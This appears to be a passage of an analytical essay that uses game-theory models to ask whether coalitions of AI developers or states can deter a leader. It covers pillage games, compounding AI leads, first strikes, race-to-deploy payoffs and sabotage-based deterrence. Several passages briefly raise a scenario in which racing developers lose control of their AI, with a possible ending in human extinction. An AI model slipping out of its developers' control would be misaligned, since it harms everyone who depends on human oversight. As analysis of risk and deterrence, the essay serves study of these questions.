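A fair objection to this approach is that no real group of developers will ever hold exactly 50, 25 and 25 per cent. If one of the smaller two reaches 25.1 and the other falls to 24.9, the first can rob the second. If the leader reaches 50.1, it can rob both. Jordan (2009), in *Power and efficiency in production pillage games*, accepts that the balance of power is typically "too delicate" to support every efficient use of resources. For example, land reform might raise total output, but the old owners would block it if losing the land also meant losing the power to demand compensation. Two AI developers that could both gain by pooling their chips might have the same difficulty. Jordan proposed a broader notion than the stable set, called the legitimate set, which can support efficient arrangements in many such games.

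The results also depend on what gives a coalition power. In *Stable sets in majority pillage games*, Jordan and Obadia assume that the larger coalition wins and that wealth only breaks ties. In the stable outcomes with three players, two share everything and the third has nothing. Putting size before wealth might suit a vote on sanctions, but it seems a poor description of a fight over data centres. Rowat and Kerber note that Jordan showed a stable set may not exist when a coalition's power is its wealth multiplied by its number of members.

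Distance also matters when players are short-sighted. In Jung's version, players must gather in one region before they can combine their power. If one player holds 60 per cent of the wealth and two others in different regions hold 20 per cent each, that division counts as stable. Jung finds this implausible because the strong player could eventually take everything. When players look ahead, distance doesn't affect which divisions of wealth last.

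Self-enforcing coalitions are more robust to shifts in power. The balanced followers hold together as long as none of them outweighs the other two, so B's power could rise from 4.1 to 5.7 at the others' expense without ruining the coalition. Near-equal power is enough, and exactly equal power is worse. If B and C had 3.9 each and D had 3.7, B and C could expel D and then stop, because neither could expel the other. D would foresee this and stay out of the coalition.

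### Costly and uncertain fights

Ties become a serious problem when attackers suffer losses from fighting. Suppose nobody attacks without at least a 10 per cent advantage in strength. B, with 4.1, has only a 5 per cent advantage over C, with 3.9, so the two are safe from each other. Once A is gone, they can therefore expel D without fearing each other afterwards. D stays out of the coalition, and A survives again. A higher threshold doesn't help, because any required advantage large enough to protect D from B and C (8 against 3.5) would also protect A from all three (11.5 against 10).

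Rowat and Kerber defend models that leave out losses from fighting by pointing out that the weaker side often gives in without a fight, as merchant ships do when they surrender to pirates. They add that such models fit best when everyone knows who is stronger. AI developers may not know which of them is stronger.

Standing aside becomes more attractive if the outcome is uncertain. Suppose each side's chance of winning is its share of the strength in a fight, winners lose no strength and losers are out for good. When the followers are lopsided, C and D have a 21 per cent chance of surviving as a pair if they help B against A and then face B. Their chance is 34 per cent if they let A and B fight first and then face the winner. When the followers are balanced, D has a 53 per cent chance if it joins B and C against A and the three then stay together. Its chance is 59 per cent if it leaves B and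 C to fight A, assuming that they let it rejoin if they win. D also does better by standing aside, but its partners have to make up a gap of only about 5 percentage points, compared with 13 for C and D in the lopsided case.

There is a little evidence that people reason this way. In a laboratory version of a similar game, players mostly formed coalitions rationally and learned to behave more strategically over time.

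### Ways to protect the weaker members

The spoils could make the followers more equal. If the lopsided followers captured and kept A's 10 units, B could take up to 3.7 and leave the rest to C and D without holding more than half of the total. C and D might then have reason to join. But the spoils could also ruin a balanced coalition. If A's data centres were in B's territory and B kept two thirds of what A had, B would end up with 10.8 of the 21.5 units and could dominate the others. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, a dissertation that lets power change with each member's share of the winnings, likewise reports that coalitions are not self-enforcing in some cases. Followers would need to agree before they act on who gets the leader's chips and weights, and to make sure that each one takes physical control of its own share.

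Repeated dealings offer another kind of protection. In *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019), groups can make temporary agreements but can't commit to future ones, and later punishment can make it unprofitable for any group to break away. Allowing the breakaway group to split again doesn't change what patient players can achieve, so the fear of being expelled next may matter less when players expect to deal with one another for a long time. But once A has gone and B holds 7 of the remaining 11.5 units, C and D can't punish B, however patient they are. They are better protected while A is still there, which gives them another reason to leave it in place.

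Binding promises would largely solve the problem. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) treats a coalition that has signed an agreement as a single player whose members settle the division of gains once and never reopen it. It warns that letting members renegotiate would probably change some of its results materially. Developers would have difficulty finding someone who could enforce such an agreement.

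An outside power might protect the weaker members. Levine and Modica, in *Intervention and Peace*, conclude that without intervention, peace generally comes after the strong have defeated the weak. Strong enough intervention can instead produce a cold peace between hostile neighbours, but they also find that intervention often only prolongs the conflict. If B, C and D are companies in one country, its government could stop B from crushing C and D, and even very unequal followers could then safely combine against A. If they are states, they could sign a treaty to protect the weaker members, but only a state stronger than B could enforce it against B, and in this example the only such state is A.

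## The view that a compounding lead outgrows any coalition

In the models so far, actors gain strength only by taking it from one another or being given it. AI developers also grow quickly by improving their AI, and on this view that growth ends coalition deterrence. If the developer with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, it will eventually be stronger than all the others combined. This can happen even if the followers trust one another completely.

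### Equal growth can still produce a dominant actor

In 1987 Niou and Ordeshook added a second period to their model of threats and concessions. In the first period each actor keeps part of its resources for defence and invests the rest. Investments grow at the same rate for everyone, and the actors then face one another again with whatever they have. In one example, each of four actors keeps 40 units for defence, and each invested unit earns 4 more.

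| | A | B | C | D | B, C and D together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 120 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 180 |
| Kept for defence | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Invested | 80 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Earned | 320 | 160 | 80 | 0 | 240 |
| In the second period | 440 | 240 | 140 | 40 | 420 |

A starts with 40 per cent of the total and finishes with 51 per cent, which makes it predominant, although it earned the same return as everyone else. Its share grew because defence used up all of D's resources, while A could invest two thirds of its own.

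A needs fast growth to overtake the other three combined. If each invested unit earns *g* more, A ends up with 120 + 80*g* and the other three with 180 + 60*g*. A is 60 units behind when *g* is 0 and gains 20 on them each time *g* rises by 1, so it draws level at *g* = 3, when both sides have 360. At any higher return, A is predominant. A return of 3 means that one unit has become four, which takes about 47 years in an economy growing at 3 per cent a year but one year for an AI capability that doubles every six months.

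Some distributions are safe however fast everyone grows. For three actors with resources *r1*, *r2* and *r3*, from largest to smallest, Niou and Ordeshook's condition is

*r1* < *r2* + *r3*/3.

Holdings of 100, 85 and 60 pass this test, because 85 + 20 is 105. Holdings of 100, 75 and 60 do not.

Four actors have the same guarantee only if all are equal. The example helps to show why. D is essential, and so able to protect itself, only if D and A together hold at least as much as B and C. Otherwise any two of the three larger actors could win without D. But when everyone keeps back as much as D owns, the same condition means that A invests at least as much as the other three combined. The distribution that protects D today therefore also helps A outgrow everyone later.

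AI developers have no exact equivalent of the 40 units, but some costs, such as securing data centres against foreign spies, weigh more heavily on small developers and leave them less to spend on research.

### A leader that also grows faster

Suppose the leader has 30 per cent of all AI capability and doubles it every 4 months, while the followers have 70 per cent between them and double theirs every 6 months. The leader doubles three times a year and the followers twice, so the leader gains one doubling on them each year. The followers start 2.3 times as strong, a lead of about 1.2 doublings, so the leader passes them after about 15 months. If the followers double every 5 months instead, the leader needs about 24 months, and if they double every 4 months, it never passes them.

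Desertion shortens these times a lot. Suppose there are four equal followers, each doubling every 6 months. If one stands aside, the leader passes the other three in just under 10 months. If that follower instead joins the leader, the two together pass the other three in less than 3 months, even if the deserter keeps growing at its old pace.

These examples assume steady doubling. Growth might instead speed up as an actor gets bigger, and then size alone is enough to widen the gap. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this for national economies, on the assumption that AI will eventually do both mental and physical work. Output could then pay for more AI labour, which would produce more output. Forethought's simplest equation is

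*Y*(*t*) = *Y0* / (1 − *k* *Y0* *t*),

where *Y0* is starting output and *k* sets the pace. With *k* at 1/6,000 and time in years, economies that start at 60 and 40 reach 120 and 60 after 50 years, and 600 and 100 after 90. The larger one's share has risen from 60 to 86 per cent, though both follow the same rule.

That calculation treats each economy as self-contained. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so the rest of the world could outgrow a leader that starts with less than half of world output. The United States has about 25 per cent. It would need more than 50 per cent to pull ahead while cutting the others off, and Forethought thinks an early lead in AI might take it there. The threshold is half of the total, as it was for Niou and Ordeshook. If the leader is below it, the followers can stay ahead by trading with one another, without punishing anyone.

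### Why AI might compound

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (AI Scenarios, 2025) argues that a state's lead in AI will compound. Once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, progress in every strategically important capability depends on how good an actor's best AI is at that research. The actor with the best AI therefore improves fastest, and its lead widens. It can then turn that lead into overwhelming military power. Superpowers that foresee this will race to get there first unless an international agreement prevents them.

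AI Scenarios expects such a race to end in one of three ways:

- One superpower wins and dominates the world permanently.
- The racers lose control of their AI, which could lead to human extinction.
- A superpower that sees it is about to lose attacks the leader's AI programme and starts a major war.

Weaker states can do little about any of this except side with a superpower and hope it wins. The first ending would take international relations from anarchy, in which no state rules the others, to hierarchy, in the terms of *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

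The lead needn't be long at the start. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, thinks a few months could be decisive if AI progress becomes fast enough. Those months might then separate roughly human-level AI from AI well beyond it. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the American Council on Foreign Relations, contains a milder version, in which rapidly self-improving AI would leave the middle powers permanently behind.

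The weak step in this argument is the claim that one factor drives everything else. A better AI researcher doesn't immediately produce drones, missiles or power stations. *Against racing to AGI* cites the view that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, and that slow progress in robotics may limit how fast anyone can build them. If so, a leader could have most of the world's AI capability for some time before it could defeat a coalition.

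The three endings also don't include a negotiated one, because AI Scenarios assumes from the start that no effective agreement exists. AI 2027, a scenario about a race between the United States and China, has war and effective surrender as possible endings too, but its third possible ending is a deal.

### Blocking the leader in time

Niou and Ordeshook reply to their own example that a coalition may be strong enough to act now even if it will be too weak later. They argue that rivals who foresee one actor becoming predominant can always form a coalition to block it first, because they hold more than half of the total until then. In the example, B, C and D start with 180 units against A's 120 and fall behind only in the second period.

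But they may not use that strength against A. Niou and Ordeshook add that the coalition may turn on a weak member instead, and their conditions show why this is tempting. If the four actors want a distribution that is safe at any common rate of growth, each must have 75 units, so B would have to give up 5. But A, B and C could instead wipe out D and finish with 122, 100 and 78 units, which passes the test for three actors (100 + 26 = 126). All three would have more than they started with, and more than 75. A would lose its chance of becoming predominant, but it would avoid a fight with the other three. If these were AI developers, B and C might keep up with A by taking over D's chips and staff.

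So the reply protects the balance better than it protects the followers, and it works only if they realise in time that they are losing. In the example of the leader that needs 15 months, followers who take 6 months to notice, agree and act must begin by the ninth month, when the leader still has only about 42 per cent of all capability. According to AI Scenarios, followers will probably realise in time only if AI progress is easy to predict or the leader fails to hide its programme. If they do, they may attack. The war in AI Scenarios' third ending is therefore a violent form of the blocking that Niou and Ordeshook describe, and a single follower may start it alone.

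### Copying the leader

Followers can also keep up by copying. Forethought considers this the best objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world, and is unsure whether the objection succeeds. The leader has to discover each new technology, while the others can buy it, take it apart or read about it. OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, made similar systems much easier to build.

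The leading country's own companies would spread its technology too. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services there. A superintelligent system might instruct German workers in building advanced robots in German factories. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. Forethought thinks a small group that had seized power might block such sales, or the United States and its allies might do so together against authoritarian countries. In the second case, a coalition would outgrow everyone else, rather than a single country.

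As in Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, members of such a coalition might fear that some of them would later be left behind in the same way. Forethought doubts this fear would stop a bloc united by ideology, or a single country whose government can keep it from splitting.

Followers can copy AI models by stealing the weights or by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. *Against racing to AGI* reports that AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and that the best-resourced states can steal from them. In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter expects this to change once AI systems do the research, because no human employee would know the important secrets and foreign states would have nobody to recruit. The commenter concludes that even a small nation with a sufficient head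 start could outgrow the rest of the world, unless the others attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Those exceptions weaken the argument a lot, since attacks and embargoes are what a coalition would threaten. Better secrecy would also do little to stop followers from learning from what companies sell and publish.

Copying doesn't help much if it takes too long. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) uses estimates that automating AI research could cut the doubling time of software progress from about six months to one or two. Suppose four followers copy everything the leader does, with a six-month delay, and their strengths simply add up.

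| Doubling time | Each follower's strength, as a share of the leader's | Four followers together |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 months | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 1 month | 1/64 | 1/16 |

The four followers together can match the leader only if their delay is no longer than two doubling times. Eight could match it with a delay of up to three, so recruiting more followers helps less than copying faster.

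Diminishing returns help followers. Suppose one generation of AI took 8 months to develop and does research twice as fast as the generation before it. If the next generation requires the same amount of research, it takes 4 months. If it requires three times as much, it takes 12, and progress slows down even though the AI doing the research is faster. A follower one generation behind then has an easier task than the leader, as well as the chance to copy the leader's work. *Against racing to AGI* notes that better algorithms might escape the diminishing returns to computing power and data, but may have diminishing returns of their own.

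### Diffusion against feedback

Sytsma puts both forces into one model, which follows a leading and a following economy. The important variables are the gap in the quality of their AI, *x*, and the gap in how widely they use it, *z*. If there is enough hardware, and once any temporary head start has ended, the gaps change at these rates:

change in *x* = *a* *x* + *b* *z*

change in *z* = *c* *x* + *d* *z*

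Copying makes *a* negative, and *d* is negative because the leader eventually runs out of new uses while the follower catches up. The other two numbers measure feedback between the gaps. Wider use yields experience that improves the AI (*b*), and better AI leads to wider use (*c*). Both gaps close if *a* + *d* is negative and *ad* is greater than *bc*. For example, suppose *a* and *d* are both −0.2, so *ad* is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, *bc* is 0.01 and the gaps close. If they are both 0.9, *bc* is 0.81 and the gaps grow, even though the follower is copying and AI doesn't directly speed up AI research.

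If better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying, *a* becomes positive, *ad* becomes negative and the gaps always grow. A shortage of hardware slows the leader, but the leader may be able to use its extra income to build more hardware than the follower can afford.

Only about 20 per cent of Sytsma's simulations ended in convergence. That figure is a poor guide to how likely convergence is, because Sytsma drew *a* evenly from the range −0.3 to 0.5, which makes it positive in five eighths of the draws. Sytsma also says that *b* and *c* have no empirical precedent. A more informative result is that *a* was positive in 96 per cent of the runs in which the leader became 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. In this model, such extreme dominance is possible but rare without AI that speeds up its own improvement.

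### What growth needs to defeat deterrence

To outgrow the coalition, the leader must grow faster than the followers combined, or start close enough to half of the total that its lower burden of fixed costs lets it overtake them. It must also keep its advances to itself for at least a few doubling times. Even if it meets both conditions and the coalition fails to stop it, the leader does not win if it loses control of its AI. *Against racing to AGI* argues that very rapid self-improvement makes this loss of control more likely.

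Fear of losing control could slow the leader down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing. When the two are nearly level, both tend to race. A state that is far ahead and sufficiently afraid of losing control may pause, because it can probably still win, while the one behind may race on and narrow the gap. A lead therefore compounds only if the leader keeps racing even when it could pause and probably still win.

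The leader must then turn better AI into enough physical power to withstand whatever the others can do to it, which is a very large step for a company. Forethought imagines a company that acquires $1 trillion of machinery and buildings and doubles them every month for nine months. It would end with $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world, but governments would have nine months to notice. Forethought originally expected each doubling to take about a year, but later came to think faster growth was more plausible.

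Finally, the lead outgrows a coalition only if the followers fail to act while they are still strong enough. Sytsma tested a follower that waits until the leader is five times richer and then tries to hold it back, for instance by restricting its access to advanced chips. When AI was speeding up its own improvement, the strongest measures prevented a hundredfold gap in only about 12 per cent of the runs that would otherwise have reached one. Acting earlier raised this to about 25 per cent. Without self-improvement, the same late measures worked 93 per cent of the time. Sytsma doesn't model alliances, so these figures apply to a single follower, or to a coalition that already acts as one.

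## The view that striking first pays before others can respond

Even a coalition that already acts together will lose if it needs a month to respond and the attack takes a week. On this view, the danger depends mostly on how much a first mover can finish before the others act. It exists even if nobody's lead is growing, and it can affect developers that are equally strong and would all prefer peace.

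### Attacking out of fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether a small chance of attack between nuclear powers could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side fears the other's fear. He asked whether this could happen even when both sides are rational and understand their predicament.

Suppose A and B each value peace at 10 and a fight that both start at 4. If only one attacks, the attacker values the outcome at 8 and the other values it at 0. Neither wants to attack a peaceful rival. But if A thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will attack, A does better by attacking.

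Now suppose neither developer knows the other's temperament. Each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other will attack whatever happens, and another 15 per cent chance that the other is nervous enough to attack if it sees a 10 per cent risk of being attacked. It does see that risk, so the chance of an attack is 25 per cent. If a further 20 per cent of possible rivals would attack at a 25 per cent risk, the chance rises to 45 per cent. The remaining 55 per cent are ordinary developers with the payoffs above, who attack when the risk exceeds a third. They therefore attack as well, which raises the chance of an attack from the original 10 per cent to 100 per cent.

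Nuclear powers reduced this fear by putting missiles in silos and submarines, where enough would survive to retaliate. If retaliation cut the value of attacking a waiting rival to 2, and the value of a fight that both sides start to 1, an ordinary developer would attack only if it put the risk of its rival attacking above 89 per cent.

AI developers may find it harder to stay calm because nobody knows when a rival's system becomes dangerous. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that threats to attack AI projects could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

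### A bargain the stronger side won't keep

Fighting destroys things, so there should usually be some division of the stakes that both sides prefer to a fight. In 1995 James Fearon offered the commitment problem as one reason they may fight anyway. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains how it arises when power is about to shift.

Suppose A is growing, but the followers together are still stronger. There are 1,000 units at stake, 100 this year and 900 later, and a fight destroys a tenth of whatever remains. If the followers attack this year, they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, so attacking is worth 630 units to them. By next year, A's progress will have cut their chance to 30 per cent, and A will need to offer them only the 243 units they could expect from fighting. Even if A hands over all 100 units this year, waiting brings the followers only 343.

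So the followers attack now. A split of 650 for the followers and 350 for A would have been better for both sides, since A can expect only 270 from the fight. A could promise that split, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise. Whether the followers attack depends on how far their chance of winning would fall. A's 100 units would be enough to prevent the attack if that chance fell only to 66 per cent, but not if it fell to 65 per cent.

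Powell finds the same mechanism in three kinds of conflict that Fearon described: preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks, and disputes over things that affect later bargaining, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Chips belong in the third group because a developer that gives them up has less to bargain with next time.

Pre-emption fits because a developer that holds back lets its rival strike first. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that this amounts to a large, rapid shift in power. Suppose two equal developers are dividing 100 units, whoever strikes first has a 70 per cent chance of taking everything, and a fight again destroys a tenth. Striking first is then worth 63 units, which is 70 per cent of the remaining 90. Each developer therefore wants at least 63 units to hold back, but that would take 126 units and there are only 100.

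When there are more equal developers, a smaller advantage is enough to make striking first worthwhile. Two developers can remain at peace unless the first to strike has more than a 56 per cent chance of winning. With five, an equal share is 20 units, so a 22 per cent chance of taking everything is enough to tempt one of them. More rivals make peace safer only if they reduce an attacker's chance of winning faster than they reduce each developer's share.

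Leventoğlu and Slantchev also criticise the theory for not explaining how fighting would solve the commitment problem. If the followers' attack sets A back by a year, they may face the same choice a year later.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which deploying artificial general intelligence first could ruin everyone. Two players decide whether to deploy a system worth *V*. Deployment costs *I*. The system is safe with probability π, which rises with time spent on safety research, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. If it is safe, the player that didn't deploy gets a share *S* of its value. The payoffs are:

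player that deploys: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

other player: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines. It therefore cancels when a player compares deploying first with coming second, and the player prefers to be first as soon as *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). Tan calls the values at which players deploy despite expecting a loss the suicide region. Here it is with *I* = 10, π = 0.5 and *S* = 0, so that the winner takes everything:

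| Lowest value of *V* at which | Catastrophe costs each player 100 | Catastrophe costs each player 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| deploying beats coming second | 20 | 20 |
| deploying brings an expected gain | 120 | 1,020 |
| the two players gain overall | 220 | 2,020 |

At a value of 60 and a catastrophe cost of 100, the player that deploys expects to lose 30 and the other expects to lose 50, so both would rather deploy first. A worse catastrophe leaves the first row unchanged and raises the second, so the suicide region gets wider.

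The incentive to deploy first is stronger if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If A thinks its own system has a 0.5 chance of being safe and B's has a 0.4 chance, then A sees deploying first as a way to protect the world from B. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, A would deploy at any positive value.

For comparison, Tan gives the value at which a nuclear power would strike first:

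*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

Here *V*\* is the lowest value of victory at which a strike is as good as waiting, *I* is the attacker's loss from carrying out the strike, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and π is now the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can be used. Waiting has a value of 0 because the two sides go on as they were. If *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and π is 0.5, *V*\* is 120. Raising *D* to 1,000 raises *V*\* to 1,020, so worse retaliation does deter a strike.

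These are the same numbers as in the second row of the table. The sums for a nuclear strike and an AI deployment are identical, and the two cases differ only in what each player expects if it waits. A nuclear power expects to keep its position, while a developer, on Tan's assumptions, expects to come second.

### Is there really no second strike?

Tan holds that an AI race has no credible second strike because safe artificial general intelligence would let its owner dominate the loser in every domain. If the system is unsafe, the loser suffers too, and waiting does nothing to prevent that.

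This argument assumes that somebody will deploy. If neither player deployed in the example, both would get 0, which is better than losing 30. Tan replies that the race is already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as the default. But deterrence and agreements are meant to influence whether a rival would hold back if A did.

Domination also takes time, and nuclear weapons would still work in the meantime. In US Senate testimony reported by The Washington Times (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND, a research institute, imagined an AI-enabled "splendid first cyber strike" that disables a retaliatory cyber strike. The target could still retaliate in other ways, unless the attack also disabled its missile submarines or disrupted the orders sent to them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States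 make its AI systems more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. If those measures worked, a rival's breakthrough would be less decisive than Tan assumes.

Having several rivals to disarm lowers an attacker's odds, as described earlier, so victory must be worth more for a first strike to pay under the nuclear formula. If A has an independent 90 per cent chance of disarming each rival, and any survivor can do the full damage of 100, victory must be worth 22 with one rival and 68 with four.

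A coalition can break the cancellation by imposing a penalty on A alone. In the table's example, a joint punishment with an expected loss to A of 50 would raise the value at which A deploys from 20 to 120. An expected loss of 100 would raise it to 220, so A would deploy only if the two players gained overall. Tan proposes something similar, a private liability backed by money that developers deposit before they deploy. The other proposal is to share the prize. With a catastrophe loss of 100, the loser would need to receive about 45 per cent of the prize to make A as cautious as the two players' joint interest requires. Both remedies work only while someone can enforce them. A winner that dominates everyone could keep the whole prize and ignore the punishment, so the punishment has to take effect before A's control is complete.

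### Enough followers, soon enough

Whether it arrives in time depends on how many followers act, and how fast. Suppose there are five followers, four must act to stop A, and each does so independently with probability 0.8. The chance that at least four act is

5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.74.

If each follower acts with probability 0.95, the chance that A's move fails is 0.98. A gains 100 if its move succeeds and loses 20 if it fails, so it holds back only if the chance of failure is above 100/120, or about 0.83. Only the second coalition therefore deters A. To deter A, each follower has to act with a probability of at least about 0.85.

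More followers don't necessarily help:

| Followers that must act | Chance that enough act, if each does with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.74 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.68 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.63 |
| 4 of 10 | over 0.99 |

At this level of reliability, adding developers helps only if the number required doesn't grow with the coalition. If each developer is 95 per cent reliable, a larger coalition does slightly better even when it still needs four fifths of its members (a probability of 0.99 when 8 of 10 are needed), but the smaller coalition was already good enough.

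These odds depend heavily on how quickly A's move becomes irreversible. Suppose each follower takes 10 days on average to respond, with the same chance of responding in each hour until it does. If A's move takes 30 days to become irreversible, each follower acts in time with probability 0.95. At 16 days the probability is 0.8. At 7 days it is only about 0.5, and the chance that at least four of the five act in time is 19 per cent. Shortening the time from 30 days to 7 is therefore enough to take the coalition from almost certain success to probable failure.

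A harsher punishment can deter even when it is less certain. If A stood to lose 50 instead of 20, a 67 per cent chance of failure would be enough, and the first coalition would deter it. Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a state can deter with even a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war. The state need not be willing to start that war deliberately, because a crisis might escalate through accident, panic or misunderstanding. A one-in-twenty chance would deter A from a gain of 100 if the loss were more than 1,900. Such threats also put the followers at risk, and they don't work if A can win before the crisis escalates.

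### When each waits for the others

Followers' decisions are correlated. They may all rely on the same intelligence report, for example, and so all act or all stay still. In the extreme case, there is an 80 per cent chance that everyone joins and a 20 per cent chance that nobody does. The coalition then succeeds with probability 0.8, even if it needs only 4 of 10. That is just below the 0.83 needed to deter A, so the larger group loses its advantage.

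Followers also respond to what they expect of one another. Suppose that each of the five followers gains 50 units if A is stopped and loses 10 units by joining, and that four must join to stop A. A follower should join if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that exactly three of the other four will join, because its own help would then decide the outcome. If it expects nobody else to join, it stays out to avoid wasting its 10 units. When all five expect this, nobody joins, and their expectation proves correct.

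Participation can also sustain itself. If each of the others joins with probability 0.8, a follower has a 41 per cent chance of being decisive, so it joins. At 0.95 the chance is only 17 per cent, so it leaves the others to act. Participation settles at about 0.94, where the coalition succeeds 97 per cent of the time. But if the followers come to think that each is less than about 45 per cent likely to join, participation falls to zero. Whether the same five developers, with the same strength and interests, form a reliable coalition can therefore depend on what they expect of each other. A might find it easier to spread doubt among them than to become stronger.

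Game theorists call a simpler version of this a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone, so hunting together and hunting separately are both stable. Babic and Wong (2026) argue that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

### When restraint pays

Several game theory models from 2026 describe when developers would choose to slow down. They mostly concern the shared danger from AI itself, so the usual punishment for a developer that abandons the slowdown is that its rival races too.

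In the model by Roussel and colleagues, nearly equal states tend to race, and a leader may pause while the state behind it keeps racing. But if losing control would be harmful enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. If the harm would be somewhat smaller, both pause if they trust each other and race if they don't. A smaller advantage from winning makes a pause possible in more cases, and so does moderate doubt that superintelligence is possible at all.

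An article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that a truce makes more sense the closer the competitors are, because it preserves the existing balance. Both claims can be true, since two nearly equal rivals may have the most to gain from a truce and also the strongest temptation to break it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. In one example, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them. The outcome depends on the rate at which racing brings disaster:

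- Below 0.5, the firms race and can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both stable.
- Above 1, keeping to a safe pace is stable, and a strategy of always racing isn't.

The middle range is another stag hunt. At a rate of 0.9, both firms would be better off at the safe pace, but a leader that slows down alone gets about 1.5 per cent less than if it keeps racing. In this range, the threat to race forever after any breach can keep both firms at the safe pace if they can detect a breach soon enough. If they see each other's progress only when a model is released, six months after it exists, a firm can race in secret for those six months and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the delay. When risk is high, the firms can keep to the safe pace however long the delay is.

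In *Racing to Ruin*, the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), model firms that can stop but never restart. The paper begins with a public discussion in January 2026, when the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In the model, all firms stop by a definite point if they see each other's decisions immediately. If they learn of those decisions only after a long enough delay, racing until disaster strikes is also stable.

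But faster news can sometimes undermine cooperation. A firm that suspects its rival will never stop may prefer to keep racing until it has proof that the rival has stopped. Faster news reduces what the firm loses by waiting, so at moderate levels of trust it can ruin a plan to stop together. Even faster news makes stopping first worthwhile, which restores cooperation.

Other writers on the United States and China disagree in similar ways. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that this holds only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. The basic game in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026)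 ends in mutual sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most growth. The possibility of pre-emptive strikes and repeated play both make the game less stable, while shared catastrophic risk could create conditions for cooperation. This last result is consistent with the other models except Tan's, where a larger shared catastrophe does not encourage cooperation because the rival is sure to go ahead.

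### From two developers to many

Nearly all of these results are for two players. Roussel and colleagues defend that choice on the grounds that few places have the computing power and talent to build superintelligence. Tan expects the cancellation to hold with more players, because each still suffers the same catastrophe whoever causes it. The result that firms stop when they can see each other perfectly also extends to larger groups. Fudenberg and Koh reason that each firm stops because the remaining firms will see it and do the same, until the last one has no reason to go on alone.

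That chain is much more fragile if the firms are unreliable, because restraint works only if every developer near the frontier takes part. If each of A's four rivals is 90 per cent likely to pause, the chance that all four do is 66 per cent. Punishment may need only some of them. If any three of the four can stop a first mover, and each is 90 per cent likely to act, the chance that enough of them act is 95 per cent. Having more developers can therefore make voluntary restraint less likely and joint punishment more likely.

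Punishing a cheat by racing also harms more of the firms that kept their word when more developers are involved. If two firms have agreed on a safe pace and one cheats, the other can respond by racing, and both bear the consequences. If five have agreed and one cheats, a return to racing also endangers the three others that kept their word. Those firms may prefer to overlook a small breach, and a developer that expects this can cheat a little at a time. To prevent that, the group needs a punishment that falls mainly on the cheat, such as cutting off its chip supply or damaging its data centres.

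## The view that the threat of sabotage is enough

Another advantage of damaging a cheat's data centres is that one state may be able to do it alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* bases Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on that possibility.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a state whose rival is close to superintelligence. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its system, and the system may endanger everyone if it doesn't. Either outcome threatens the state's survival, so the state will disable the project if it can. Promises of good behaviour wouldn't change this. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that Russia wouldn't be reassured if America said a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. If every major power expects sabotage, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance.

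Such an attack would be preventive, because the rival has not yet attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja see the bid for total dominance as the real aggression and describe the threat of sabotage as an effort "to maintain some balance of power".

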